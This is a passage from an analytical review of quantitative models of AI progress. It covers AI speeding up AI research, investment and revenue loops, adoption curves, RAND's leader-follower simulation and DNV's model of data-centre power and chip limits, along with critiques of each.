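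The elasticities can also fall. If AI makes one part of training much more efficient while another part stays the same, the other part eventually uses most of the compute, and further gains in the improved part hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

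Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters even more in a model that includes revenue. AI systems may become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at the work that customers pay for. The research loop would then speed up while revenue did not. A model with a single variable for capability cannot represent this divergence.

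### Researchers as a stock

Researchers are a stock too, and money cannot increase it at once. A simple version separates trainees, T, from trained researchers, L:

change in T per year = hires − T/τ

change in L per year = T/τ − xL

where τ is the average training time in years and x is the share of trained researchers who leave each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If training took six months and a tenth of trained staff left each year (both illustrative), 28 percent of the research staff would still be in training at a company that doubled every year, and 37 percent at one that tripled. Headcount therefore overstates research capacity, most of all when a company is growing fast.

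Hiring can slow research at first. Suppose a lab with 100 trained researchers takes on 100 trainees, and for a year each trainee produces nothing and takes up a quarter of one trained colleague's time. Research capacity falls to the equivalent of 75 trained researchers, then rises to 200 when the training ends. A model in which new money turns into research immediately would not show this dip.

AI also changes this part of the model. If the research loop speeds up only the routine work, trained people remain the bottleneck and b falls as AI improves. If companies hire fewer beginners because AI does the tasks that beginners used to learn from, the flow into the trained stock falls some time later. Salaries also compete with chips for the same budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training a leading model.

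### Two other ways to model the money

The equation for K has no upper limit on outside finance. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) starts from a similar equation for capital, with an exponent that corresponds to q, then replaces it with a more detailed one. In that version, reinvested profit and outside finance increase capital, while depreciation, the cost of raising the finance, and operating and compliance costs that rise with capability reduce it. Outside finance each year cannot exceed a fixed multiple of existing capital. Companies use the capital to order compute, which arrives after a delay and costs more per unit when orders are large.

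They conclude that under these constraints, capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. In the invented industry, for example, if financing is limited to 30 units a year for every 100 units of compute, and r is 0.5, compute cannot grow faster than 30 percent a year, however good the industry's prospects look.

The conclusion depends on profit having diminishing returns to capital. But in the same equations, profit can rise with capability and capability rises with compute, which is how q could exceed 1. Jafari and colleagues assume that this effect is too weak to outweigh the diminishing returns. Even with limited capital, capability could still become infinite in finite time by their criterion if the research loop were strong enough and no physical limit intervened.

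A model can also leave out the investment loop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Compute in this model doubles every six months whatever the AI companies do, but the research loop is still included. The pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute. For the same compute, progress is ten times as fast with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with one that automates machine learning engineering.

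Gan's main result depends on this choice. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the time a cheating country would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. Monitoring therefore has to become stricter to deter cheating, and in the central example neither country can be sure of gaining from the agreement after month 18.9.

The assumption is reasonable for a short pause, because companies have already ordered much of the hardware. But Gan applies the argument to a proposed five-year pause, in which compute would grow about 1,000-fold while capability stood still, and someone would have to pay for those chips. In the invented industry, a pause that holds r at 0.5 leaves self-financed growth at zero, and investors would have less reason to fund further growth if no better models were coming. Adding the investment loop would probably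 slow Gan's clock, though a government could keep it running by buying chips for its own security.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the research loop so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The summary also says that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the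 benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's numbers to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. The result surprised them because three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of its own position. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

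In tests of whether AI can invent new training methods, however, AI agents were still far from reliably beating the methods that people had designed. Each of the 140 tasks, published in May 2026, required an agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system and to show that the improvement held across different settings and scales. The agents found it easier to tune existing methods than to invent new ones.

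Both findings can be right, because they concern different parts of research. If research steps happen one after another, AI can make the whole process 1.7 times as fast by removing about 41 percent of the time it takes, and all of that saving could come from coding, debugging and waiting for experiments. People would still supply the new methods, which would limit the speed-up. If finding new ideas took up a third of the original time, research could become at most three times as fast, even if AI made every routine step instantaneous.

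Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic get smaller as the measure moves from code output to progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, and METR found that the pace of improvement doubled. A modeller who used the eightfold figure for b would make the loop far too strong. OpenAI announced, in news covered by The Decoder, that its researchers' output of tokens (the units of text that language models process) more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This figure has the same weakness, since it measures how much the researchers use AI and not what they get from it.

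A 1.7-fold speed-up does not by itself satisfy the acceleration condition, because a fixed boost to researchers would make progress faster but would not make it keep speeding up. The condition depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point on Epoch AI's index has recently been adding more than the one before, which is the direction acceleration requires. In their simplest forecast, they expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. That forecast extends the recent pace in a straight line, so it does not depend on the loop strengthening.

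Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so future measurements may be less clear. An error in the capability score carries over to both b and c.

### Revenue or expectations

The investment loop is easier to check because companies report their finances to investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That is about $2.09 in adjusted operating costs for each dollar of revenue. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay and differs from the cash OpenAI used, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. Even so, revenue covered neither OpenAI's operating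 costs nor its expansion.

OpenAI's costs fell from about $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, when it earned $6.7 billion and lost $10.1 billion, to $2.09. But while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each new dollar of revenue. If that ratio held, the loss would keep growing as revenue grew, even as the margin improved. OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply while releasing better models. These changes push r in opposite directions, and one quarter's revenue is not enough to separate their effects.

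Anthropic is closer than OpenAI to breaking even. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted margin of 15 percent. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. But this accounting difference cannot explain why Anthropic roughly breaks even while OpenAI loses more than it earns.

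Revenue from customers thus comes close to covering Anthropic's current costs, while OpenAI depends on outside finance. Cunningham and colleagues judge that AI companies' budgets in general rest largely on investors' expectations. The two companies' valuations also depend on expected future earnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

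So F needs a decision rule instead of a fixed value. The rule should include revenue, because growing sales do much to persuade investors. Suppose that investors in the invented industry supply three units of money for every unit by which revenue rose over the past year. If r is 0.5 and compute has just grown by 50 percent to 100 units, revenue has risen by 16.7 units. Investors then provide 50 units, compute grows by 50 percent again, and the resulting rise in revenue brings in 75 units from investors the next year. Revenue acts here mainly as a signal to investors, who provide 50 units in response to its growth, while companies reinvest only 20 units of it directly.

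Growth of this kind depends on investors continuing to supply three units for each unit of extra revenue. If they supply only two, compute grows by a constant 33 units a year instead of by 50% a year. If they supply one, growth halves each year and compute levels off at about 133 units, even though the technology and customers are unchanged.

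## Modelling adoption and learning from use

The investment loop in the previous section had no customers in it. Revenue depended on compute alone, as if every new chip found a buyer at once. In practice people take up a new product over years, and the standard model of how they do so comes from Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many others have already bought:

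new adopters per year = (p + qA/N)(N − A)

Some letters have a different meaning in this section. N is the number of potential adopters, and A is the number who have adopted so far. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence everyone else.

Suppose the invented AI industry has 100 potential client firms, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 (all illustrative). Firms adopt at a rate of 2 a year at first. The rate rises to a peak of about 11 a year shortly after year seven, when about 47 firms have adopted, and then falls. After ten years 76 firms are users, compared with 18 if firms ignored one another (q = 0).

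Two feedback loops produce this curve: a reinforcing loop, in which users attract more users, and a balancing loop, in which each adoption leaves fewer firms that could still adopt. Bass tested the equation on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, but forecasting before the peak is harder.

Unlike a household that has bought its first refrigerator, an AI customer can cancel the next month. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many variants of the model, including one that subtracts users who leave. If a tenth of the invented industry's users left each year, adoption would level off at about 77 firms instead of 100.

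### A ceiling that moves

The Bass model treats the number of potential adopters, N, as constant, which is hard to defend for AI. Better systems can do work for firms that had no use for the old ones, and lower prices bring in firms that could not justify the cost. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1994 variant in which price changes speed up or slow down adoption but do not change N. They also describe a 1987 variant for successive product generations, which comes closer to fitting AI because each generation takes over its predecessor's users and adds potential users of its own.

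The simplest fix is to calculate N from capability. Suppose, again for illustration, that N rises from 100 to 150 firms when AI systems go from completing 20 percent of office tasks to completing 30 percent. If this happens at the peak, new adoptions rise from 11 to 15 a year. But the yearly rate at which remaining firms adopt falls from 21 to 15 percent, because users are now a smaller share of the market. That is plausible if the added firms are, say, small law firms that know nobody who uses the product. If they read the same news as everyone else, the modeller should make influence depend on the number of users rather than their share.

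When N, the number of firms able to adopt, keeps rising by 10 a year, adoption eventually settles at 10 firms a year, and at any time about 24 firms are able to adopt but have not yet done so. The adoption rate is then set by growth in capability rather than by word of mouth. Capability then feeds the investment loop by creating potential users.

But capability is less closely linked to N than it may seem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared what workers do with AI against "exposure scores", which rate how much of a job AI could affect. The scores explained some of the variation between occupations, but far from all of it.

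### Access and intensity

In the Bass model, a firm with one chatbot subscription adds as much to the stock of adopters, A, as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. Measures of adoption have the same problem, and their figures vary enormously depending on what counts as adoption.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted every two weeks, of whether firms have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation, gives the newest national totals, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives them by firm size. A separate survey covers generative AI use among people of working age. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes its results on use at work in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and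 on private use in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares an earlier round of both surveys with a survey of executives.

| What is counted (United States) | Period | Percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | To 4 October 2026 | 24.6 | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees (six-survey average) | To 4 October 2026 | 40.7 | Willison |
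| Workforce at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78 | Allen |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter 2026 | 39.2 | FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which generative AI helped | Second quarter 2026 | 6.3 | FRED Blog |
| Work hours that generative AI saved | Second quarter 2026 | 2.2 | FRED Blog |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI outside work | Second quarter 2026 | 54.8 | FRED |

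FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives yet another count, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026, but it appears to cover only customers of the payments company Ramp.

Allen attributes the spread mostly to firm size. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ 56 percent of the workforce. But size cannot explain all of the spread. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper, reports that the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26 put adoption at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by staff. The executives' 78 percent is also weighted by staff, so the remaining gap of 46 points presumably reflects who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that Census respondents may have only substantial use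 in mind, and that senior managers may feel pressure to report some use. A modeller should take the whole history of A from one survey.

Intensity of use is much lower than access on any of these counts. Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 suggests that people who use AI at work do so in roughly 16 percent of their hours, up from about 15 percent in late 2024, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report, in the data release accompanying the Census working paper, that 57 percent of firms using AI use it in only one to three business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The revenue equation therefore has to multiply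 the number of users by use per user and by price, and the three can move in different directions.

The Census figures also show why the ceiling is so hard to estimate. Adoption rose from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The illustrative Bass model, with N set to 100 percent of firms, produces that rise in almost exactly the same time, but so does a version with a ceiling of 50 percent and q raised to 0.63. Three years later, adoption would be 56 percent in the first version and 44 percent in the second. Growth is already at its fastest in the version with the lower ceiling, while it is still accelerating in the other.

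### Time to reorganize

Firms that have bought AI still have to change how they work. A modeller can represent this with a second stock, of firms that have reorganized, which fills from the stock of adopters after a delay. If the delay averages four years (an illustrative figure), the invented industry has 46 adopters but only about 20 reorganized firms in year seven, and 76 adopters and 43 reorganized firms in year ten. If reorganized firms buy several times as much AI as the others, AI suppliers' revenue keeps rising well after the surge in new customers has ended.

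Reorganization may also never happen. In the Bass equation, everyone eventually adopts if p is above zero, but in the theoretical economy of *AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026), adoption can stay low even though the technology is available and works. AI spending below a threshold achieves nothing, because a firm first has to pay for data systems, compliance and restructuring. Workers learn AI skills only if they expect firms to invest, and for some parameter values firms find investment worthwhile only if workers have those skills. Suzusho does not estimate whether this happens in any real economy.

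Adopting AI too hastily can also cause problems. Najafabadi, Luna-Reyes and DePaula (2026), in *The Capability-Friction Dynamics*, draw a causal loop diagram of public agencies that deploy AI under political pressure and neglect the data management it depends on. This neglect later reduces both their performance and public trust. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* presents a diagram, built from literature and consultations with six experts, in which rising costs and distrust likewise offset early gains. Neither diagram has equations yet, so the strength of these balancing loops is unknown.

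### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Adoption matters more if using AI also improves it. A country that deployed AI first would then learn faster, improve its systems, deploy them more widely and pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this for two economic blocs. It assumes that AI can do any work a person can and stays under control.

The stocks in Sytsma's model are gaps between the leader and the follower, measured as natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero is parity, 0.5 puts the leader 65 percent ahead, and 4.6 is a 100-fold lead. X is the gap in the quality of the technology, Z in how widely each bloc deploys it, H in the hardware to run it, and Y in income per person:

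change in X per year = φ + aX + β × (the smaller of Z and H)

change in Z per year = ξ + ρX + bZ − τ × (Z − H, when positive)

change in H per year = ψ + μY + cH

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The coefficients a, b and c set how each gap changes by itself. A value of −0.15 means that the gap closes at 15 percent a year, as the follower imitates and invests. The term β represents learning from use, and includes only deployment that the hardware can support. Better technology increases deployment through ρ, a shortage of hardware limits deployment through τ, and extra income adds hardware through μ.

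Income depends on the technology and deployment gaps and, with a weight of 0.3, on a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. In the version with fast capital, investment adjusts at once and Y is X + Z. With slow capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap by 7 to 12 percent of the difference each year. When hardware is the bottleneck, H replaces Z in the income equation.

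A lead can grow in three ways. If a is positive, better technology speeds up its own improvement through the research loop described in the previous section, and deployment hardly matters. If a is negative, the lead can still grow through use. With spare hardware, the loop from deployment to learning and back has a gain of βρ/(ab). With scarce hardware and fast capital, the loop runs from income to hardware to learning, with a gain of βμ/(a(c + μ)). Either loop widens the lead if its gain is above one, but if the gain is below one, the lead closes once the head start is over.

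In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three gaps close at 15 percent a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With spare hardware the gain is about 3.6 and the leader pulls away. With scarce hardware it is about 0.67 and the follower catches up. If μ doubles to 0.1, the gain rises to about 2.7 even with scarce hardware, because the leader can now buy its way out of the shortage faster than its hardware lead erodes. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level. At 0.003, roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, the gain is only 0.03.

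### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, across four lengths of head start with fast and slow capital. The simulation drew each coefficient independently, with every value in its range equally likely. Both β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1, a from −0.30 to 0.50, and the productivity of an AI worker from 1 to 16 times a human's.

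| Head start | Fast capital: lead closes | Fast capital: 100-fold income lead by year 20 | Slow capital: lead closes | Slow capital: 100-fold income lead by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but barely changes how often the lead closes, which depends on the feedback coefficients rather than on where the blocs start. In the remaining runs the gap is widening, but the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

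About half of all runs ended in a 100-fold lead, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 had a positive value of *a*. In another 80, the lead came from the hardware loop. It came from deployment and learning alone in only two, because runs that started that way usually ran short of hardware.

The headline result therefore depends heavily on the range for a. Five eighths of that range is positive, so roughly 2,500 runs had self-improving technology from the start. Nearly four in five of those reached the 100-fold mark, compared with about one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of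 the speed-up. Extreme outcomes would be far less common if rivals copied nearly all of the speed-up. Sytsma presents the runs as a range of possibilities, not as a forecast, so the result does not mean that there is a 50 percent chance of dominance.

Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. One package, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold lead in 6 percent of the runs with self-improving technology and 68 percent of the runs without it. "Ecosystem containment", which limits the leader's sales in other countries through standards and purchasing rules, did so in less than 1 percent and about 15 percent, respectively.

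Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the self-improving runs, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it came early and 12 percent of the time at the five-fold mark. It fits the other runs less well, because at the five-fold mark weak denial succeeded in 30 percent of them and strong denial in 93 percent, although these percentages are based on only about 80 runs.

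A lead can become permanent in the model partly because the equations are linear. This simplification means that a gap that starts to widen by itself never stops widening. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

### Does use improve capability?

Sytsma gives β a wide range because learning from use at this scale is "entirely without empirical precedent". The mechanism is plausible because customers find failures that developers did not think to test for, and their corrections can become training data. But use is concentrated in a few kinds of work. According to Bonney and colleagues, 85 percent of firms whose workers use generative AI report using it for writing or editing, and about half for finding information. More data from editing emails probably teaches a developer little about running a factory. If so,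 β should fall as deployment grows, but Sytsma keeps it constant.

The evidence on recent progress also suggests that customers' data plays a modest role. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, which leaves 20 percent for everything else. Customers' data could still contribute to the underlying pace of progress, but comparing companies will not show how much, because better models also attract more users. A developer could measure the contribution directly by training two versions of a model with the same compute, one with customers' data and one without.

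The evidence on how fast followers catch up is also indirect, because it comes from outside AI. Sytsma bases the speed at which the technology gap closes on studies of how quickly research loses its value, commonly put at 15 percent a year, which would halve a lead in under five years. For deployment, Sytsma uses smartphones, whose adoption took four years to rise from 10 to 50 percent. Open-weight models could provide a more direct test, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, where the developer sees little of how they are used. If data from users were decisive, open-weight developers should fall steadily further behind companies that keep their models closed.

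Sytsma's equations, however, use the gap in quality between leader and follower rather than the lag in months. Suppose a follower is three months behind. If the best models double in quality every year by some measure, the leader is 19 percent ahead. If they quadruple every year, the leader is 41 percent ahead. A follower can therefore stay three months behind while the gap in quality grows, as one would expect if AI is speeding up AI research.

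Wide deployment can even help the follower, which can train its own model on answers from the leader's public model. RAND's model does not include this effect. In the illustrative case with spare hardware, the lead would start to shrink only if copying cancelled almost three quarters of the leader's learning from use.

In this model, the lead would not last if a follower could copy everything and hold the technology gap at zero. The hardware and deployment gaps would shrink at nearly every value Sytsma sampled, and the hardware gap would halve in under four years at mid-range values. This assumes that only income limits how many chips and how much power the follower can buy for its data centres.

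## Modelling limits from chips, electricity and the environment

A company that can pay for a data centre may still be unable to get processors or a grid connection. The model of the invented AI industry does not yet include these limits, so a modeller has to add them.

As before, companies in that industry want to add 30 percent to their compute each year and retire 20 percent. Suppose each unit of new compute needs 1 megawatt (MW) of power at first, and utilities can connect at most 40 MW of new data centres a year.

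| Year (illustrative) | Compute with no limit | Compute with 40 MW a year, same chips | Compute with 40 MW a year, new chips 5 percent more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 157 | 161 |
| 10 | 259 | 186 | 245 |
| 20 | 673 | 198 | 423 |

If the chips stay the same, the limit takes effect in the fifth year, and compute levels off at 200 units, where retirements also equal 40. If new chips do 5 percent more computing per megawatt each year, the limit takes effect three years later, and compute keeps growing, though its growth slows towards the same 5 percent a year. If the chips improved by 10 percent a year, the limit would never take effect. A model of electricity limits therefore also needs to model chips.

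### How DNV's model builds data centres

DNV's simulation, which Özgün, McConnell and colleagues describe in *Feeding the Machine*, includes both. It covers 1980 to 2060 and separates AI data centres from general-purpose ones, which handle storage, web hosting and business software. Population, the number of internet users and the price of electricity are external inputs.

The model centres on three stocks: the number of data centres, their computing capacity and their power capacity. Each new data centre adds to all three, but not in the same proportion. As an illustration, suppose ten old data centres each have 10 units of compute and draw 10 MW, and companies open two new ones with 30 units and 15 MW each. The number of data centres rises by 20 percent, power by 30 percent and compute by 60 percent. The new data centres do twice as much computing per megawatt as the old ones, but the average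 across all twelve improves by only 23 percent because the old ones are still running.

The efficiency of a new site depends on its chips. Özgün and colleagues sort these into four generations by process node, a nominal transistor size in nanometres (nm): legacy (28 nm or more), mainstream (14 to 22), advanced (5 to 10) and leading edge (3 or less). Within a generation, the size S first shrinks over time, to represent research, and then shrinks further as manufacturers gain experience. Two equations give the output and power use of a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits:

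calculations per second per die = β × (S_ref / S)ⁿ

power per die = P₀ × (S₀ / S)^α

The exponent n is typically between 1.7 and 2.0, so halving the transistor size makes a die 3.2 to 4 times as fast. If α is positive, the die also draws more power, and computing per watt improves only if α is smaller than n. Özgün and colleagues give no value for α. If α were 1, halving the transistor size would double the die's power draw and multiply its computing per watt by 1.6 to 2.

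The price of a die follows a learning curve:

price = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−λ)

Here Q is the number of dies ever made, C₀ is the price when that number was Q₀, and λ sets how fast experience lowers the price. If λ is 0.32 (an illustrative value), each doubling of Q cuts the price by 20 percent. A manufacturer that has made a million dies and makes a million more each year reaches the first doubling after one year, the second two years later and the third four years after that, so the price falls at a steady rate only if production keeps growing.

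Demand for computing determines how many data centres companies want to build, and a single rule determines how many they can:

share of desired building achieved = the smaller of (available power / required power) and (available chips / required chips)

If companies want 100 data centres and have half the necessary power and 80 percent of the necessary chips, they build 50. More chips would make no difference. If available power rose to 90 percent of what they need, chips would become the limit and they would build 80. More efficient chips also help, because they lower the power required. A modeller could add a third ratio for sites, since local votes can block data centres even where power is available. The rule also needs a maximum of 100 percent. The published formula lacks one, so companies with twice the power and chips they needed would build twice as many data centres as they wanted.

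### The feedback loops

Özgün and colleagues count five reinforcing loops and four balancing ones. Three of the reinforcing loops raise the limits. When data centres strain the grid, utilities invest, and more power becomes available after a delay, which is a common cause of overbuilding. When companies order more chips, manufacturers expand and learn, the price of a die falls, and cheaper computing attracts more users. The third loop is named after Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. More production leads to smaller transistors, which make data centres more efficient and profitable, and the profits lead to more building and more chip orders.

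In the main balancing loop, companies build data centres when demand exceeds their capacity, and each new data centre narrows the gap. In two other balancing loops, operators respond to costs that rise relative to the price of computing. They buy more efficient chips when energy costs rise, and build larger data centres, which are cheaper per unit of compute, when equipment costs rise.

Özgün and colleagues also describe a reinforcing loop called "pressure buildup", in which companies want more data centres but can build a smaller share of them, so construction slows and unmet demand grows. But under their own rule, wanting more data centres does not slow construction. If there is power for 50 data centres, companies that want 100 build half of them, and companies that want 200 build a quarter, which is still 50. The power shortage instead disables the main balancing loop, because construction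 no longer responds to unmet demand.

The description also uses "demand-supply gap" in two opposite senses. In the main balancing loop, the gap is unmet demand, and a wider gap leads to more building. In another loop, competition lowers the quality of service, customers leave, and the gap widens, which makes sense only if the gap is surplus capacity. The simulation's equations may well be consistent, but readers cannot check them without the model files.

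### What the simulation found

In Özgün and colleagues' base run, data centres' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing by an average of about 4 percent a year. Better chips slow this growth but don't stop it. They present the run for North America, so the quadrupling may apply only to that region. In the model, the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts (GW) a year, but this limit never takes effect.

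The paper models a shortage by cutting the available grid power to 50 and then 25 percent of its level in the base run. Power capacity and energy use fell in proportion at AI data centres, while general-purpose ones were unaffected. Yet the paper also states that the shortage affects general computing as competition for power increases. The model's rule for building data centres does not resolve this discrepancy, because it does not specify how the two types share scarce power. AI may bear the loss because it is still expanding when the shortage begins in the 2030s, whereas general computing grows slowly and eventually levels off.

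The paper has other inconsistencies. It defines "mainstream" chips as 14 to 22 nm, but in the results they are 28 nm or more, which is its definition of legacy chips. According to the abstract, AI overtakes general computing in the 2030s, but in the results its power capacity pulls ahead only in the 2040s, as demand accelerates. Mainstream chips also seem to make up nearly 80 percent of new AI deployments at present, although the definitions place AI accelerators in the advanced generation. If the simulation starts AI data centres on such old chips, it leaves room for a large efficiency gain that the industry has already made.

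Recent data suggest that the base run is too slow, at least for the next decade. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate from International Energy Agency (IEA) data that data-centre capacity has grown by about 15 percent a year over the past five years. At that rate it would quadruple in less than ten years rather than thirty-five. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* cites an IEA estimate that AI-focused sites used about a third of data centres' electricity in 2025 and will use about half by 2030. That would bring AI level with general computing earlier than in DNV's results.

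The assumption of an ample grid looks doubtful too. Some American data centres under construction will each use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households, according to Climate Interactive. At about 1 kilowatt per household, the ratio it gives for a smaller site, that is 0.6 to 5 GW. Three of the largest would use all the grid capacity that the base run allows in a year. However, some operators generate their own power on site, which DNV's limit mostly does not cover. Chips are scarce as well, and Nachtrieb and Smith draw on a January 2026 article about the shortage of graphics processors by the AI company Clarifai. DNV's model limits chip production only for the world as a whole, so it cannot represent a country that loses access to advanced chips through export controls.

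### The record of past forecasts

A sceptic could reply that forecasts of computing's electricity use have usually been far too high. Özgün and colleagues review past forecasts. In 1999, a *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills suggested that computers and the internet would use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade, but by the mid-2000s the share was a few percent. In 2015, researchers predicted that data centres' use would triple in ten years, but it stayed at about 1 to 2 percent of the world's electricity for the rest of the decade. Some people expected Bitcoin to use as much electricity as the whole world, but it has used less than 0.5 percent of the world's electricity.

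The forecasters had mostly extended past growth and underestimated improvements in efficiency. Data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56 percent in the next five years and then barely grew. Operators had learned to run many virtual servers on one machine, improved their cooling and moved work from small company server rooms to large, efficient sites.

A more recent projection also looks too high. Climate Interactive once cited a figure of 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh) for the electricity that data centres and cryptocurrency would use in 2026. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Even if cryptocurrency used another 0.5 percent of the world's electricity, the total would have to rise by more than 60 percent in a year to reach 1,050 TWh.

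However, the 2015 prediction now looks more accurate than Özgün and colleagues suggest. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, data-centre capacity has grown by nearly 13 percent a year since 2015, a rate that more than triples it in a decade. Capacity can exceed the electricity used, since a site may run below its maximum. But the prediction covered ten years, and it looked least accurate in the first five, before the AI boom.

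The record is strong evidence against models that hold growth or efficiency constant. It is weaker evidence against DNV's, in which operators respond to high energy costs by buying better chips, as they did in the 2000s. Some of the earlier savings also cannot be repeated. Suppose a data centre once used as much energy for cooling and other overheads as for computing, and has since cut the overhead to a fifth of the computing load. If the computing load is unchanged, total energy use has fallen by 40 percent, but removing the remaining overhead would save only another 17 percent. Özgün and colleagues' model starts in 1980, so they could have tested it against the record, but they do not report whether it reproduces the flat years after 2010.

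### Direct and indirect rebound

More efficient computing is also cheaper, which can set off the rebound effect described earlier. The rebound is direct when people use more computing because it is cheaper, and it is called Jevons' paradox when the extra use outweighs the efficiency saving. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that the paradox applies to AI, and that the strength of the rebound depends on business incentives, regulation and social norms as well as on technology.

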